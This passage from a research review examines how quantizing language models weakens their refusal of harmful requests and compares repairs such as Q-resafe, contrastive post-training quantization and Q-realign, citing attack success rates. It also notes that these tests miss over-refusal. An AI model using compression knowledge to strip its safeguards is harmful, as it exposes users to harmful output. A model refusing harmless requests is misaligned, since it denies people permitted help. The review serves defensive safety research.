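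The invalid replies also affect how the original losses should be interpreted. AWQ lowered the share of unsafe Arabic replies from Llama from 21.4% to 11.1%, but invalid replies rose from 46.0% to 63.8%, so the model had become less coherent rather than more compliant. GPTQ raised Qwen's share of unsafe Arabic replies by 3.1 points and its share of invalid ones by 6.0 points. SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method, made about 99% of Gemma's replies invalid. On two other benchmarks, which have no label for invalid replies, the classifiers recorded a 100% attack success rate for the same model.

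Al Hakim and colleagues also varied the share of protected weights in Llama. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 English requests that a model should decline, the attack success rate was 4.3% with 60% protected, 5.1% with 40% and 4.8% with 20%. Ranking the weights by the importance formula from *Q-resafe* gave 3.4% to 4.0%. AWQ without protection scored 6.0% and the original model 6.1%, so there was no loss to recover, and we can't tell from this test how many weights would need protection to recover one.

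One experiment reversed the ranking, protecting the weights ranked least important for fairness relative to general ability. The Gemma model became slightly more biased than under plain AWQ, as expected if the ranking identifies the weights that matter for fairness. Al Hakim and colleagues didn't run this reversed test for safety.

### Retraining the compressed model

The main repair in *Q-resafe* uses preference training. For each prompt, the 16-bit model and the quantized model both write a reply. DPO then trains the quantized model to prefer the 16-bit model's reply to its own. The patched weights are

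Q = Q₀ + rounded(M ⊙ AB)

Q₀ is the quantized matrix, and AB is a LoRA update. The mask M is 1 for weights that rank high on the importance formula and 0 elsewhere, so the patch changes only those weights. The researchers recalculated the ranking during training because the ranking changes as the model learns.

They varied the share of weights that the patch could change in a 4-bit Llama-2 model:

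| Share of weights the patch could change | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 42.2% | 13.9% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Changing a fifth of the weights undid about two thirds of the loss of refusal, and it took three fifths to undo nearly all of it, which suggests the damage wasn't confined to a few weights. But the starting rate of 42.2% almost exactly matches the rate of the QLoRA model trained on harmless conversations, so the patch probably repaired damage from fine-tuning rather than from rounding.

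Restoring refusal didn't require selecting weights either. Ordinary DPO on the same QLoRA model reduced attack success to 2.4%, the same as the selective patch. The patch mainly saved computing time, taking 1.2 GPU-hours instead of 3.8. SFT left attack success at 26.9%. DPO may have worked better because each pair includes the quantized model's own reply as the one to avoid.

The patch also worked on models quantized with methods that don't require training on new data. It lowered attack success from 23.9% to 5.5% under NF4 and from 19.2% to 5.2% under an 8-bit method, LLM.int8(). The study gives no 16-bit results for the same test, so it is unclear how much of the 23.9% and 19.2% was due to rounding.

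The evidence is mixed on whether the patch recovers old behaviour or adds something new. The patched 4-bit Llama scored 7.14 on the conversation test MT-Bench, compared with 6.65 for the 16-bit original, so training did more than restore the original performance. Refusals don't show the same gain. The patched 4-bit Gemma had an attack success rate of 10.1%, compared with 9.2% for the original, even though the original had plenty of room for improvement. This favours recovery, as expected when the original model writes the preferred replies. Applying the same patch to the 16-bit model would test this directly, since any improvement there would have to be new.

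### Changing where the rounding errors fall

Some repairs leave the model's original behaviour alone and change only the errors that rounding adds. To see why this could help, consider what many quantization methods try to minimise. For a layer with weights W and inputs X, the reconstruction error is

‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²

where Q means rounding. The formula adds up the squared errors in all the layer's outputs. Suppose one candidate shifts 100 unimportant outputs by 0.1 each, for a total of 1.0. Another shifts a single output by 0.5, for a total of 0.25, but that output decides whether the model refuses. The method would choose the second candidate. It also measures the error on calibration text, which may contain no refusals.

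*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* replaces this target. The method rounds both weights and activations to 4 bits, and before rounding it applies an adjustable matrix T and its inverse:

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

The two sides are equal, so T changes nothing until rounding begins, and then it determines where the errors fall. The researchers choose T to minimise

KL(aligned model ‖ quantized model) − α × KL(base model ‖ quantized model)

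The first term keeps the quantized model close to the aligned one, and the second pushes it away from the base model. The first is calculated on the aligned model's 500 most likely tokens, and the second on the 500 tokens where the aligned and base models differ most. The calibration text was 128 passages from Wikipedia, so the method never trains on refusals.

On Llama 3.1 8B, minimising squared error gave the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest SafetyBench score, 57.2%. The new target scored 60.1%, compared with 62.6% for the original model. Removing only the second term lowered the score to 57.5%, which isolates the term's effect as a modest gain of 2.6 points. Scores ranged from 58.1% to 60.1% as α varied from 0.1 to 1, with the published setting scoring highest.

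SafetyBench is also a poor test of refusal, as Kharinaev and colleagues' results showed. The study of the new target includes one test of harmful requests, on Qwen2-7B, in which the new target gave the lowest attack success of the compressed versions. These results are fairly good evidence that a low reconstruction error needn't preserve safety knowledge, but weaker evidence that the new target preserves refusals.

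Round-to-nearest, the simplest method in the comparison, gives evidence against erasure of the fine-tuning update as a general explanation. Erasure should return a model to its base, but rounding reduced Llama's SafetyBench score to 37.5%, well below the base model's 50.3%. Perplexity also rose from 7.2 to 118, so rounding had damaged the whole model.

Xu and colleagues similarly recovered refusals without retraining. They used separate step sizes in the key-value cache, which reduced the rounding error.

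Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, used quantization to restore refusals that a model had already lost. They fine-tuned aligned models on data containing some harmful examples and then quantized them to 8 bits. For each layer of the original aligned model, they trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of harmful prompts from those of harmless ones. They then adjusted the quantizer's scales and clipping limits, which determine how far it cuts back the largest weights, to minimise

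- the reconstruction error, for harmless prompts
- λ × log(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), for harmful prompts

Here h is the quantized layer's activation, and w and b define the classifier's boundary. The second loss shrinks as a harmful prompt's activation moves further onto the harmful side of that boundary, and λ sets how much this loss counts.

With 10% harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, the harmful score on AdvBench requests (out of 100) changed as follows:

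| Model | After fine-tuning | After quantization with the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 44.2 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4 | 5.8 |

Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell by 0.5 to 2.3 points. Liu, Sun and colleagues had found that ordinary 8-bit rounding left harmfully fine-tuned Llama-2 models as harmful as before, so the recovery must have come from the new loss or from the larger weight changes that clipping allows.

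Tan and colleagues restored refusals lost to harmful fine-tuning without retraining the weights one by one, which suggests that the fine-tuning had left much of the refusal mechanism in place. Chhabra and Khalili's strengthening of the refusal direction and Farn and colleagues' merging suggest the same. But Tan and colleagues' repair deliberately pushes harmful prompts towards refusal, so it may add more refusal than the model had lost. It also provides little evidence about how ordinary rounding causes a loss, because the refusals it restored were lost to fine-tuning. It does show that a quantizer can strengthen refusal if somebody chooses its settings for that purpose, which agrees with Kaya's finding that errors of the same size can strengthen or weaken refusal.

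The main tests in all four studies don't measure over-refusal, because they check general ability with ordinary questions rather than harmless requests that sound dangerous. A repair that made a model refuse anything suspicious would look successful on these tests.

### Training at the precision people will use

A developer can avoid later rounding by training the model in its final low-precision format. LLM-QAT does this by simulating 4-bit weights throughout training. It didn't protect refusal in *Q-resafe*, where the 4-bit Llama trained on harmless conversations still had an attack success rate of 16.9%. Training at low precision lets a model adapt to rounding, but the model also learns from whatever data the developer supplies. After the DPO patch, the rate was 1.6%. The patched 4-bit model takes up 3.5 GB, compared with 12.6 GB at 16 bits, so a low-precision format can evidently store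 the weights needed for refusal.

OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025, by post-training them with most of the weights already in MXFP4. Safety tests of the released models therefore measure the same 4-bit weights that people download, and rounding can reduce refusals only if someone compresses the models again. These tests can't show whether training in 4 bits made the models refuse less, because that would require a comparison with a 16-bit version trained on the same data.
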